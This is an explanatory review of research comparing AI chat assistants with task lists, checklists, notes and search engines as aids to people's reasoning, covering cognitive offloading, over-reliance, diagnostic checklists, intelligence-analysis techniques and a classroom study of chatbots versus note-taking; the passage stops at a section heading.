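# AI Chat Assistants, Task Lists and Independent Reasoning: What the Evidence Shows

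## What is being compared, and what counts as supporting reasoning?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a chat program that runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. People use these assistants for analytical work such as summarising reports, weighing evidence or choosing between options. By late 2025, 21% of US workers said they did at least some of their work with AI, according to survey figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), by Margondai, Rader and colleagues. People also still use older aids to thinking, such as task lists, checklists, notes, search engines and reference works. These do less for the person, so they could support that person's own reasoning either better or worse than an AI assistant does.

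Suppose a city employee has a week to read ten documents and recommend whether the city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Two traffic studies give different estimates of how many cars a charge would remove. Shopkeepers predict heavy losses in a survey, but sales figures from another city show none.

A task list is a list of things to do, such as reading the traffic studies, phoning the transport office and finishing a draft by Thursday. It keeps the employee from forgetting a step, but it doesn't help them decide which traffic study to believe. An action plan breaks a single job into concrete steps, such as writing down each document's main finding, grouping the documents that conflict and looking for the reason behind each conflict. A checklist has the same questions for every policy, such as who paid for the study, what it compared and how old the data are. It shows the reader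 what to check, but the reader has to find the answers. Notes record the contents of the documents, so two conflicting figures can appear side by side.

An AI assistant can take all ten files and return a recommendation with reasons, or do much smaller jobs, such as finding a half-remembered passage or criticising a draft. It can also keep the task list, as a journalist who tried this describes in the Tom's Guide article *I replaced my to-do list with ChatGPT Tasks*. We therefore learn little from knowing which tool someone used unless we also know which part of the work they handed over.

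### Offloading memory and offloading inference

Psychologists call this handing over of mental work cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined it as physical action that changes a task's information processing requirements to reduce mental effort. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The definition is neutral about whether offloading is good, and it covers both writing a shopping list and requesting a finished policy paper.

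A person who uses a task list no longer has to remember what to do next, whereas a person who asks an AI assistant for a recommendation also hands over the work of inferring what follows from the evidence.

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on "intention offloading", which means setting up an external cue to prompt an intended action later. Diary studies suggest that forgotten intentions make up 50–70% of everyday memory failures. In a common laboratory task, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, while remembering to drag certain circles to a different side. They typically get 50–60% of those special circles right from memory alone and 90–100% with reminders. The reminders help people carry out an instruction but don't help them judge whether it makes sense, and the same is true of a task list in analytical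 work.

A list item can look analytical because of reasoning done before it was written. Whoever wrote "Check whether both traffic studies count delivery vans," for example, had already noticed that the studies might count differently, and the list only records the result of that thought.

Generative AI can take over the noticing. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) contrasts it with earlier digital tools, which mostly supported narrow, low-level mental work, whereas generative AI supports synthesis, comprehension and reasoning. Risko told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that offloading is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours". Gilbert, who wrote the 2016 definition with Risko, is sceptical that widespread loss of skill will follow. In the same article, Gilbert points out that maps reduced people's incentive to memorise routes but not their ability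 to do so.

Research on calculators gives Gilbert some support. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' problem-solving skills. Generative AI might break this pattern because it composes the thought as well as storing or calculating, but they regard this as a hypothesis with early and limited support. That seems right, because the distinction between memory and inference identifies which work people have handed to a tool, but only experiments can show whether handing it over does harm.

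Using an assistant does not always mean handing over the inference. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a student with a mathematics problem who might let the AI submit the answer, review the AI's solution, ask for an explanation with the solution, or ask only how to approach the problem. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) notes that two people can each consult an assistant ten times, with one delegating language polishing and the other the core argument. Counting uses would not distinguish them. Shaw and Nave call the extreme case cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

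The purpose of the task also matters. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) uses the term "answer offloading" for handing off the work that a task is meant to give practice in. This describes a student who has an assistant write a practice essay, but not the city employee who has it convert miles to kilometres.

### When reliance is right and when it is wrong

An assistant's output may be correct or incorrect, and the person may accept or reject it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, set out the four outcomes this way:

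| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Output is incorrect | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Both terms describe what people do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance from trust because someone may distrust an assistant and still copy its answer when a deadline is near.

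A hypothetical example shows why researchers need both rows of the table. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One person accepts every answer, so they over-rely on all 20 errors and finish with 80 correct. A more careful person accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 75% of the wrong ones, finishing with 72 + 15 = 87. If the assistant improves to 98 out of 100, the uncritical person scores 98, while the careful person, with the same habits, scores about 90 because there are hardly any errors left to catch and many correct answers to reject by mistake. A person can therefore get a good total score without scrutinizing the answers at all, and this will happen more often as models improve.

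It is awkward to call every accepted error a failure. Passi and colleagues borrow a case from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person who is usually 60% accurate consults an AI that is 99.999% accurate. Suppose the person is unsure and defers to the AI, which happens to be wrong. Judged only by its outcome, which is how most experiments grade, the choice is over-reliance. Judged as a strategy, it is sensible, because the AI was more likely to be right.

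Chat answers are even harder to fit into the table because they are often partly right. A summary of ten documents might get nine right and misread one, so accepting it involves several decisions at once. The influence of chat answers is also harder to measure. Older experiments have people commit to an answer, show them the advice, and count how many switch or how far they move towards it. A person who guesses 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 55 has moved three quarters of the way, a "weight of advice" of 0.75. Agreement alone is weaker evidence of influence, since the person may have thought the same all along. People who open a chat window often have not formed an answer yet, so there is no starting point for measuring movement.

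### Three measures that can disagree

Assisted performance is how well people do while the aid is available, and unaided performance is how well they do after it is taken away. How accurately people judge their own work is a third, separate measure. For the city employee, these would be the quality of the memo, the ability to answer the council's questions without a laptop, and an accurate sense of whether the memo is good.

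The measures can move in opposite directions even with simple tools. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes three experiments, each with 172 participants, in which offloading raised immediate performance but lowered scores on a surprise memory test. When participants knew the test was coming but still had to offload, the drop in scores almost disappeared. This suggests that scores fell largely because people stopped trying to remember once the tool seemed to make it unnecessary.

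People can misjudge their own performance of either kind. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites work by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet inflated people's estimates of their own knowledge. Pillay reports recent studies in which people were overconfident about the quality of their AI-assisted work.

Assisted performance alone is weak evidence of whether an aid supports reasoning, because a person who pastes in a correct answer scores as well as one who worked it out. It is still the most important measure when someone needs the right answer today. Evidence about the person's own reasoning has to come from unaided tests, the quality of their explanations, or whether they catch the assistant's mistakes.

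Judging one's own work is part of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. Metacognition also governs when people use an aid, and they are not especially good at deciding this. Gilbert and colleagues describe a version of the circles task in which a remembered item earns 10 points without reminders and fewer with them. Someone who gets 55% right from memory and 100% with reminders earns an average of 5.5 points per item from memory, so they should refuse reminders when each reminded item earns 5 points and take them when it earns 6. People consistently take reminders more often than their own accuracy justifies. In one experiment, people's beliefs about their memory predicted how often they set reminders, even though those beliefs did not correlate with their actual accuracy. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*,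 note that attempts to correct such biases have had mixed results. People who misjudge when they need a reminder probably also sometimes misjudge when they need an assistant's analysis.

A scaffold is support that structures a person's thinking without doing it for them. The checklist question "what did this study compare?" is a fixed scaffold, identical for every user. An assistant that reads the employee's draft and asks why it omits the second traffic study is an adaptive scaffold, because it responds to what the person wrote. Designers can also build scaffolds into the interface, such as a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) also treats the timing of a learner's access to the AI as scaffolding.

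### How to read the effect sizes

Studies score people on different scales, so researchers convert differences into common units. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ pooled standard deviation

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), people who had talked to an AI coach rated their progress at 3.45 on a seven-point scale two weeks after setting career goals, against 3.02 for people with no support. The standard deviations were 1.35 and 1.22, which pool to about 1.29. Dividing the difference of 0.43 by 1.29 gives an effect size of d = 0.33. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the coached group rated their progress higher than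 about 63% of the unsupported group did. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. However, a small effect on a serious medical error may matter more than a large effect on a quiz.

Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate d. With 20 participants in all, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of about 0.48, while with several hundred the two are practically equal.

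An odds ratio suits yes-or-no outcomes. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), 72.8% of people who wrote their own goals had acted on more than one of them two weeks later, compared with 46.6% of people whose goals an LLM had written. The odds are about 2.7 (72.8 to 27.2) and 0.87 (46.6 to 53.4), so the odds ratio is about 3.1. The ratio of the percentages is only about 1.6, so readers who mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of percentages will overestimate effects on common outcomes.

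Schimpf and colleagues also compared the AI coach with a set of written questions and found no statistically significant difference (d = 0.08). This does not establish that the two aids are equal, because with about 110 people in each group, the plausible range for d is roughly −0.2 to 0.35, which includes a modest advantage for either.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given one group an AI assistant and another a plain task list, set both the same analytical problem and compared their reasoning. Several come close, including *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), which compared a ChatGPT-based guide in an augmented-reality headset with step-by-step paper instructions and with no help. On first attempts, participants succeeded at 70% of tasks with the AI guide, about 29% with paper and 20% without help. But only 12 people took part.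 The tasks were applying a tourniquet and making tea and two snacks, and following a recipe correctly requires little weighing of evidence.

Other studies come close to this comparison but change a different part of it. *Splitting User Stories Into Tasks with AI* (2026) compared task lists that software planners made with AI with lists they made by conventional methods, which tests who should write the list. The conventional lists fitted the project better, while the AI-generated ones covered more activities, including some that nobody had asked for. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) draws on a trial in which people reflected on their careers either in conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, or by answering fixed written questions. The conversation group ended less committed to their career plans. Weaker commitment could reflect confusion or healthy second thoughts, so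 it doesn't measure how well people reasoned.

Research conventions help explain the gap. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of randomised experiments, includes only studies with a control group that had no AI, and excludes comparisons with active alternatives such as structured hints. This makes the averages easier to interpret but leaves out the studies that would be most informative about simpler aids.

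Indirect comparisons can still narrow the answer. Comparing an assistant with a search engine shows what changes when the tool also synthesizes the information. Comparing it with fixed written questions shows what conversation adds to structure. Even a control group with no tool is informative if the task is a twenty-minute laboratory exercise, because people are unlikely to forget what comes next and a task list would probably have changed little. This reasoning doesn't apply to a project that runs for weeks, where forgetting steps is a real risk and a list is useful.

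These trials cannot be used to rank assistants and checklists by subtracting one result from another. If an assistant beats no help by 0.4 in one study and a checklist beats no help by 0.3 in another, it does not follow that the assistant beats the checklist by 0.1, because the people, tasks and tests all differed. It also matters what the control group received. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5 for a set of fraction problems, while the 318 in the control group had a sidebar with three worked solutions they had already seen, which resembles a page of notes more than a task list.

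The published trials also used different models, many of them much weaker than the assistants of late 2026. A stronger model should raise assisted performance and make fewer errors for people to accept. Its effect on unaided performance is harder to predict, because people who copy an answer don't get more practice when the answer is correct.

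## What do task lists, action plans and checklists do for thinking?

A task list works like the reminders in the numbered-circles task. Once the city employee has written down "phone the transport office", they can stop rehearsing it and concentrate on the second traffic study. But a reminder only helps someone who knows how to begin. An item like "Sort out the traffic evidence" can stay on a list for days because it has no obvious first step.

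An implementation intention, a term from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, is a more concrete kind of plan that ties an action to a situation, usually in the form "when X happens, I will do Y". The employee might write, "When I get back from Tuesday's meeting, I will put the two traffic estimates side by side and note which vehicles each one counts." The person decides in advance when and how to act, and the situation then serves as the cue. *TaskGenies* (Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues, 2013) cites controlled experiments in which people who had to make concrete plans followed through more often, for example on getting flu shots and on exercising after a heart attack. Both activities take little analysis, and the hard part is doing them.

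Those experiments don't show whether people benefit from having a plan or from thinking it through. If the benefit comes from the thinking, a plan written by somebody else should help little. Kokkalis and colleagues set out to separate the two explanations, and their work is the closest precursor to comparing an AI assistant with a task list.

### Writing a plan and receiving one

TaskGenies was a to-do list system that paid online workers four cents a job to break strangers' tasks into steps. In the first experiment, 280 people in the United States each entered ten tasks they hoped to do soon and ten that had been lingering. One group got no further help, which makes it the closest match to a plain task list. A second group received ready-made plans by email, and a third received emails at the same times asking them to write their own. Both kinds of email also urged people to do the first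 step right away. A week later, everyone was asked to mark the tasks they had finished.

| Experiment | Group | People assigned | Tasks finished in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No plans | 94 | 37.8% |
| First | Asked to write their own plans | 93 | 40.0% |
| First | Plans written by online workers | 93 | 47.1% |
| Second | No plans | 300 | 49.9% |
| Second | Plans written by other participants and online workers | 88 | 55.5% |
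| Third | No plans | 20 | 43.1% |
| Third | Plans reused from similar tasks | 19 | 56.2% |

In the first experiment, people finished about 9.4 of 20 tasks when given ready-made plans, 8.0 when asked to make their own and 7.6 with no plans. The test statistics imply that ready-made plans had an effect of about d = 0.5 compared with no plans and about d = 0.36 compared with asking people to plan. The difference between asking people to plan and giving them no plans was not statistically significant.

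Participants did not have to submit their plans, so the researchers could not tell how many people wrote one. The 40.0% figure therefore shows what happens when people get an email asking them to plan, which is easy to ignore. It does not show that thinking through one's own plan is useless. The flu-shot and exercise experiments came closer to testing planning itself.

Ready-made plans helped most with tasks where the first step was probably least obvious. For tasks that participants classed as high-level, the completion rate was 44.3% with plans and 29.7% without. For small, well-defined tasks, the rates were 44.9% and 39.6%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Plans also helped more with lingering tasks than with recent ones.

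Kokkalis and colleagues also argue that plans worked better when the person writing them had enough context, but their evidence for this is weak. Plans raised completion by 8.6 percentage points for tasks that outsiders could understand and by 8.2 points for tasks that needed more explanation. Only the first gain was statistically significant, largely because there were nearly five times as many tasks of that kind. The difference between clearly worded tasks, where plans added about 9 points, and vague ones, where they added 2, is more persuasive, although only 183 tasks were vague.

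In the second experiment, participants were supposed to write plans for one another. They wrote 7.4 each on average and received 20, and paid workers wrote the rest. Those who wrote more plans for others tended to finish fewer of their own tasks.

The third experiment used software to match each task with one of 6,000 earlier tasks and reuse its plan. Some matches were sensible, such as "prepare dinner" with "make lunch", but others were absurd, such as "Practice accepting my feelings" with "Practice my French". The group that received these plans still had a task completion rate 13 percentage points higher than the comparison group's. That estimate is rough because the experiment had 39 people. The emails themselves may also have acted as reminders, since the comparison group received none.

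In the fourth experiment, online workers wrote 30 plans under each of four procedures, and one of the researchers rated the plans' quality without knowing which procedure had produced them. The best plans came from workers who first rated plans for other tasks, then started their own, and saw other people's ideas only midway. Under the other procedures, about a third of the plans were spam or solved the wrong problem. One worker, asked to plan how to finish a book called *The Hidden Reality*, split the instruction into separate words.

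A good plan records thinking that somebody has already done. One TaskGenies user said the best plans "told me something new", such as the existence of a nearby group that met weekly to practise German. The user could not have put that suggestion on a plain task list without already knowing about the group. Like an assistant's advice, the ready-made plans could supply new information, which may explain their advantage over a plain list as much as their structure does.

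Outside help does not always make people more likely to act. In *Optimized but Unowned*, people whose goals were written by an LLM were less likely to act on them than people who wrote their own. The TaskGenies participants had chosen their own tasks and received only the steps. That may explain the difference, but no single experiment has varied both who chooses the goal and who writes the steps.

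### What ready-made plans leave out

Planning takes effort now and its benefits come later, so people often skip it. *Creating Better Action Plans for Writing Tasks via Vocabulary-Based Planning* (Kaur, Williams and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which people preferred plans made by others, partly because those plans included approaches they would not have thought of themselves. But outsiders often lack context. A stranger who can plan a trip from an airport to a hotel would struggle to plan the revision of a research paper, because each change depends on the rest of the paper's argument.

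Kaur and colleagues tried to make such planning easier with a fixed vocabulary of 18 writing steps, such as adding a sentence or checking the flow of a paragraph. They derived the steps from comments on academic papers and Wikipedia articles. Online workers then turned comments on Wikipedia articles into plans, with or without the vocabulary. With it, they took 87 seconds per plan on average, compared with 120 seconds without it, and their plans had slightly more steps.

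The vocabulary was less useful to eight mentors at a technology company who planned revisions to their interns' papers, and it saved them no significant time. Six of the eight papers were early drafts, and many of the mentors' comments called for more thought about the content. One intern complained that the comment "we might fold Related Work into Intro" had become an instruction to delete the related-work section.

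That complaint matters for analytical work because the plan turned a possibility raised in a comment into a decision that nobody had thought through. Something similar could happen to the city employee if a colleague's remark that "the higher estimate might include delivery vans" went on the list as "remove the higher estimate".

The interns and online workers usually ranked either kind of plan above the original comment. They often preferred the freer plans for early drafts because some included steps for thinking the problem through. Kaur and colleagues measured these preferences but did not test whether following the plans improved the writing.

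### Early machine-made planning aids

Software can also change which task a person feels like doing next. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and colleagues built a to-do list that assigns points to each task, as Scientific American's *“Cognitive Prosthesis” Enhances Productivity* reported in 2019. An algorithm calculates the points from the tasks on the list, how much the person dislikes each one and how much time is available. It sets them so that the task with the best immediate reward is also a good choice in the long run, which counters the pull of easy but unimportant work.

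In one experiment, 120 people received a list of writing assignments. Of those who used the tool, 85% finished all of them, compared with 56% of those who did not. This is a large effect on procrastination, but it doesn't show that the tool improved reasoning, because a poorly argued piece of writing counts as finished too. At the time, the tool could handle only short lists.

In *JUMPSTARTER*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to write the plan itself. JumpStarter prompts the user for background on a goal, breaks the goal into a tree of subtasks and drafts material for each one, such as an email or a schedule. For a PhD application, one subtask might be finding recommenders, which then splits into a subtask for each professor. The system carries relevant information from one subtask to the next, so the user does not have to retype it.

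Ten people each used JumpStarter and ChatGPT to plan a personal goal, with up to 25 minutes for each tool. Both tools ran on GPT-4o, so the study compared two ways of organising the same model's help. Participants rated the quality of their plans at 5.9 out of 7 with JumpStarter and 3.3 with ChatGPT. They also found JumpStarter less mentally demanding and explored more parts of their plans with it, an average of 4.5 compared with 2.9 for ChatGPT. One participant said of ChatGPT, "I have to keep the structure in my brain".

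This suggests that a visible task structure can make an assistant easier to use. But the study was very small, and participants knew which tool they were rating when they scored quality. Nobody wrote a plan on paper for comparison, and Zhang and colleagues did not follow up on whether participants reached their goals. One participant became less confident after seeing how much work the goal involved, which could equally mean that they were discouraged or that they had a more realistic view.

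### Checklists for medical diagnosis

Diagnostic checklists are meant to improve doctors' reasoning. Doctors often miss a diagnosis because they never consider it or because they settle on another one too early. A general checklist has the same prompts for every patient, such as "consider alternatives". A differential diagnosis checklist lists possible causes of a particular symptom, so it also contains medical knowledge.

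*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested both ideas with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath and could order any of 30 diagnostic tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group got the same instruction and a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the right answer for three of the six patients. The researchers warned these students that the list might not include the right answer.

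| Condition | Final diagnosis correct | Right answer among the student's own written ideas | Average time per patient | Average confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list or prompt | 49% | Not recorded | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Prompt to write down ideas | 53% | 69% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| Prompt and a list without the right answer | 43% | 66% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |
| Prompt and a list with the right answer | 75% | 89% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |

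The list helped a great deal when it contained the answer. Accuracy with a list that lacked the answer was slightly below the control group's, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The prompt to write down ideas did not significantly improve accuracy either.

The third column helps explain the gain. With the prompt alone, 69% of students' written lists included the right diagnosis and 53% of final answers were correct, a gap of 16 points. When the checklist contained the right diagnosis, the figures were 89% and 75%, a gap of 14 points. The checklist seems to have helped mainly by bringing the right diagnosis to mind, with little sign that it made students better at choosing among the diagnoses they had considered.

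Whether such a list is worthwhile depends on how often it contains the answer. If that happens with probability p, the expected accuracy is:

0.75p + 0.43(1 − p)

This exceeds the control group's 49% once p is above about 0.19. A list of common causes would easily pass that threshold for most patients, but it is most likely to omit the correct diagnosis when the patient has a rare disease.

Students with either version of the list were also about ten points more confident than the control group, after adjusting for case difficulty and whether the answer was right. So when the list lacked the right answer, they were more confident but no more accurate.

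General prompts to think harder have sometimes failed to improve accuracy. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW, whose letters stand for prompts such as "Sure?", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". Doctors and medical students worked through ten cases designed to trigger common biases. Those who used SLOW averaged 2.8 correct cases, compared with 3.1 in the control group, and did not take measurably longer.

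About three quarters of the 300 people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving too few to detect a small effect. Even so, the confidence interval excludes a benefit larger than about half a case in ten. In separate interviews, doctors liked the tool and felt it made them more thoughtful. Users' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether a checklist improves their judgment.

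Other reviews and trials are more encouraging. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, concluded that guided reflection and cognitive forcing consistently helped. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, reviewed research up to February 2022 and found 14 studies that measured diagnostic outcomes. Seven showed improvement, six showed none and one was mixed.

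Checklists did less well in the more rigorous studies. Four of the five before-and-after studies found a significant benefit, but only two of the six randomised trials did. A before-and-after study can make a checklist look better than it is, because people may improve simply by taking a second look.

Both successful randomised trials involved reading medical images or traces. In one, people reading X-rays with several abnormalities found 50.1% of them with a checklist and 41.9% without. *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students* describes a trial of this kind, in which 40 students attended a lecture and then read 18 chest X-rays, half of them with a checklist. In the other successful trial, people reading heart traces corrected 27% of their errors with a checklist and 4% without.

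These tasks suit a checklist because the reader can look at each part of the image in turn. Al-Khafaji and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their review. Checklists with concrete actions, such as taking a history or measuring an interval on a heart trace, reduced errors in five of seven studies, while those aimed at the doctor's thinking reduced errors in four of ten. The numbers are small and some checklists fell into both categories, so the pattern is worth further research but is not yet established.

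The best overall estimate is a small benefit. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) pooled controlled experiments on checklists and other aids to clinical reasoning, from 29 studies with 2,732 participants. Without the three studies that had trained people with the tool first, the effect was g = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a tool did better than about 58% of those without one.

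The effect could be even smaller in hospitals. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that experiments tend to use difficult cases and inexperienced participants, who may have more to gain. Experimenters also make people use the checklist every time, which doctors may not do on a busy ward. Checklists can take extra time and lead to more laboratory tests and scans. Kämmer and colleagues found that students using checklists took longer but ordered no more tests.

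### Structured methods for intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts' work is closer to the city employee's, since they weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence. After the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Western governments promoted "structured analytic techniques" to reduce bias in this work. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

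The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) illustrate the problem with this in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*. Suppose five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. ACH ranks B as more likely because its total is −1 and A's is −2, even though four of the five pieces strongly support A. The rule comes from the idea that scientists test theories by trying to disprove them, but in intelligence work a single piece of contrary evidence rarely disproves a hypothesis.

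Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts read about a detained man and estimated the probability that he belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. This gives the problem a correct answer, which comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence:

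probability of a tribe ∝ its share of the population × the probability of the evidence if he belongs to it

The Dengo made up 45% of the population and the Conda 30%. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the evidence is 2.25 times as probable for a Conda as for a Dengo, which makes the Conda 2.25 × 30 ÷ 45 = 1.5 times as likely as the Dengo. With the two smaller tribes included, the final probabilities are about 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo. An analyst has to combine the population shares with the evidence to get this right, and no step in ACH ensures that they do.

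The ACH group was better at judging which pieces of evidence were useful. But the analysts without ACH were slightly more accurate, and their probabilities were more consistent with one another. So the technique may have helped people examine the evidence but hindered them in putting it together.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same 50 analysts worked and found that 80% of the control group had drawn up their own tables, similar to those used in ACH. Most of the ACH group departed from the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the official training but provides less evidence on whether tables help. The sample was also small, and the analysts had about 14 months' experience on average.

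A mathematical correction worked much better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100%, and then averaged the estimates of several analysts. This reduced the average error by 61% without changing how any of the analysts reasoned.

### Does finishing more tasks mean reasoning better?

Completing a list can help reasoning indirectly. An employee who reads all ten documents has more information to reason from than one who forgets two. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which splitting a large task into small ones led to higher-quality work and made interruptions less disruptive.

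However, the TaskGenies experiments and the reported result for Lieder's tool concern only how much people finished. If the task is "choose a pension", a careless choice counts the same as a careful one. Finishing a task is also not always the right aim. One TaskGenies user pointed out that tasks often linger because more urgent ones keep coming up.

Completing the steps of an analysis is not enough to make the conclusion better. In Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, students in every condition ordered an average of 22 to 24 tests per patient, but their accuracy ranged from 43% to 75%. The doctors who used SLOW had to complete its checklist after each case and were no more accurate for it. The intelligence analysts who had eight steps to follow did slightly worse than those who had none.

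A list is limited by what its writer knew. The differential diagnosis checklist could remind students of a disease because a medical expert had included it. The city employee writes a task list without such expertise, so an employee who has never heard that drivers may avoid a charge by taking longer routes around the centre will not list "check for extra traffic outside the zone".

A list also doesn't show whether an item rests on a mistaken premise. Suppose one item is "work out why shopkeepers in our city expect losses when shops in the other city had none". The sales figures might cover only large chain stores, which would make them weak evidence about small shops. The item will stay the same until the employee notices the problem.

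A list also cannot respond to an argument. After reading "consider the opposite", the employee might write one weak objection to the charge, dismiss it and move on. A colleague or an AI assistant could point out a stronger objection, although the assistant might be wrong, and people do not always check the plans and arguments it gives them.

A plain task list contains no conclusions about the evidence, which has the advantage that its owner can't pick up a wrong answer from it. Lists that include more of the analysis offer less of this protection. For example, a list of 17 diagnoses can leave out the right one, and ACH's scoring rule can favour the wrong hypothesis even when the analyst has rated every piece of evidence correctly.

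## Do people understand more with an AI assistant than with notes or a search engine?

An employee who has listed all ten documents still has to understand them. They could take notes, look up background with a search engine or ask an AI assistant to explain. Researchers have compared these aids directly, and some have tested what people still knew after they stopped using the aid.

### Notes and chatbots in the classroom

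*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with note-taking in seven English secondary schools. The researchers recruited 405 pupils aged 14 to 15 and analysed the results of 344. Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each.

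Every pupil studied one passage with the chatbot alone. For the other passage, 184 pupils took notes without the chatbot, while 160 had both the chatbot and a notepad. The researchers could compare each pupil's two scores, which largely removes the effect of differences in ability. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turbo, a model far weaker than those of late 2026. Before each task, pupils watched a demonstration and read suggestions for studying actively, such as looking for connections between ideas.

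Three days later, the pupils took an unannounced test. Literal questions covered facts stated in the passage. Comprehension questions required pupils to connect several parts of it or work out something it only implied. For free recall, pupils wrote down everything they remembered, and markers checked it against 50 ideas from the passage without knowing which aid the pupil had used.

| Test (maximum score) | Group 1: chatbot alone | Group 1: notes alone | Group 2: chatbot alone | Group 2: chatbot and notes |
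|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal questions (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Pupils did better with notes alone than with the chatbot on all three tests, with effects of d = 0.44 for literal questions, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.21 for free recall. Kreijkes and colleagues calculated d from the spread of the differences within pupils. The more usual pooled standard deviation gives similar values for literal questions (about 0.48) and comprehension (about 0.36).

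Adding notes to the chatbot helped much less. The gains were d = 0.13 for literal questions and 0.14 for comprehension, both only just statistically significant, and free recall did not improve. One reason may be that pupils copied the chatbot's answers into their notes. For about a quarter of the pupils who had both aids, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's answers, and for 16% the overlap was more than 90%. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest disabling paste or having pupils put the chatbot away before they take notes.

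The pupils tended to favour the chatbot. Among those who used the chatbot and notes separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, while the rest had no preference or were unsure. They also rated the chatbot more helpful for understanding and learning the text. In the other group, 51% preferred having both aids and 16% preferred the chatbot alone.

Most pupils used the chatbot for more than avoiding reading. Of their 4,929 messages, 46% asked for more information or a deeper explanation, such as "why did it take so long to free nelson mandela". Only 15% asked for summaries or key points. But the test covered only the passages, so pupils got no credit for anything else the chatbot taught them. That is a fair test for an employee who must master ten particular documents, but less fair for someone exploring a new subject.

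The experiment had no group that only read the passages. Kreijkes and colleagues had too few pupils to add one, and they assumed that almost any active study method beats passive reading. Without that group, we can't tell whether the chatbot harmed learning, did nothing or helped less than notes. The pupils were also more used to taking notes. About half did so often or always when reading for school, while about 15% used an LLM that often.

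The test was a surprise, which may also matter. In *The Comprehension Gap*'s software experiments, offloading did little harm to memory when people knew a test was coming. Pupils revising for an exam might therefore use a chatbot more carefully than these pupils did.

### How much of the note-taking should AI do?

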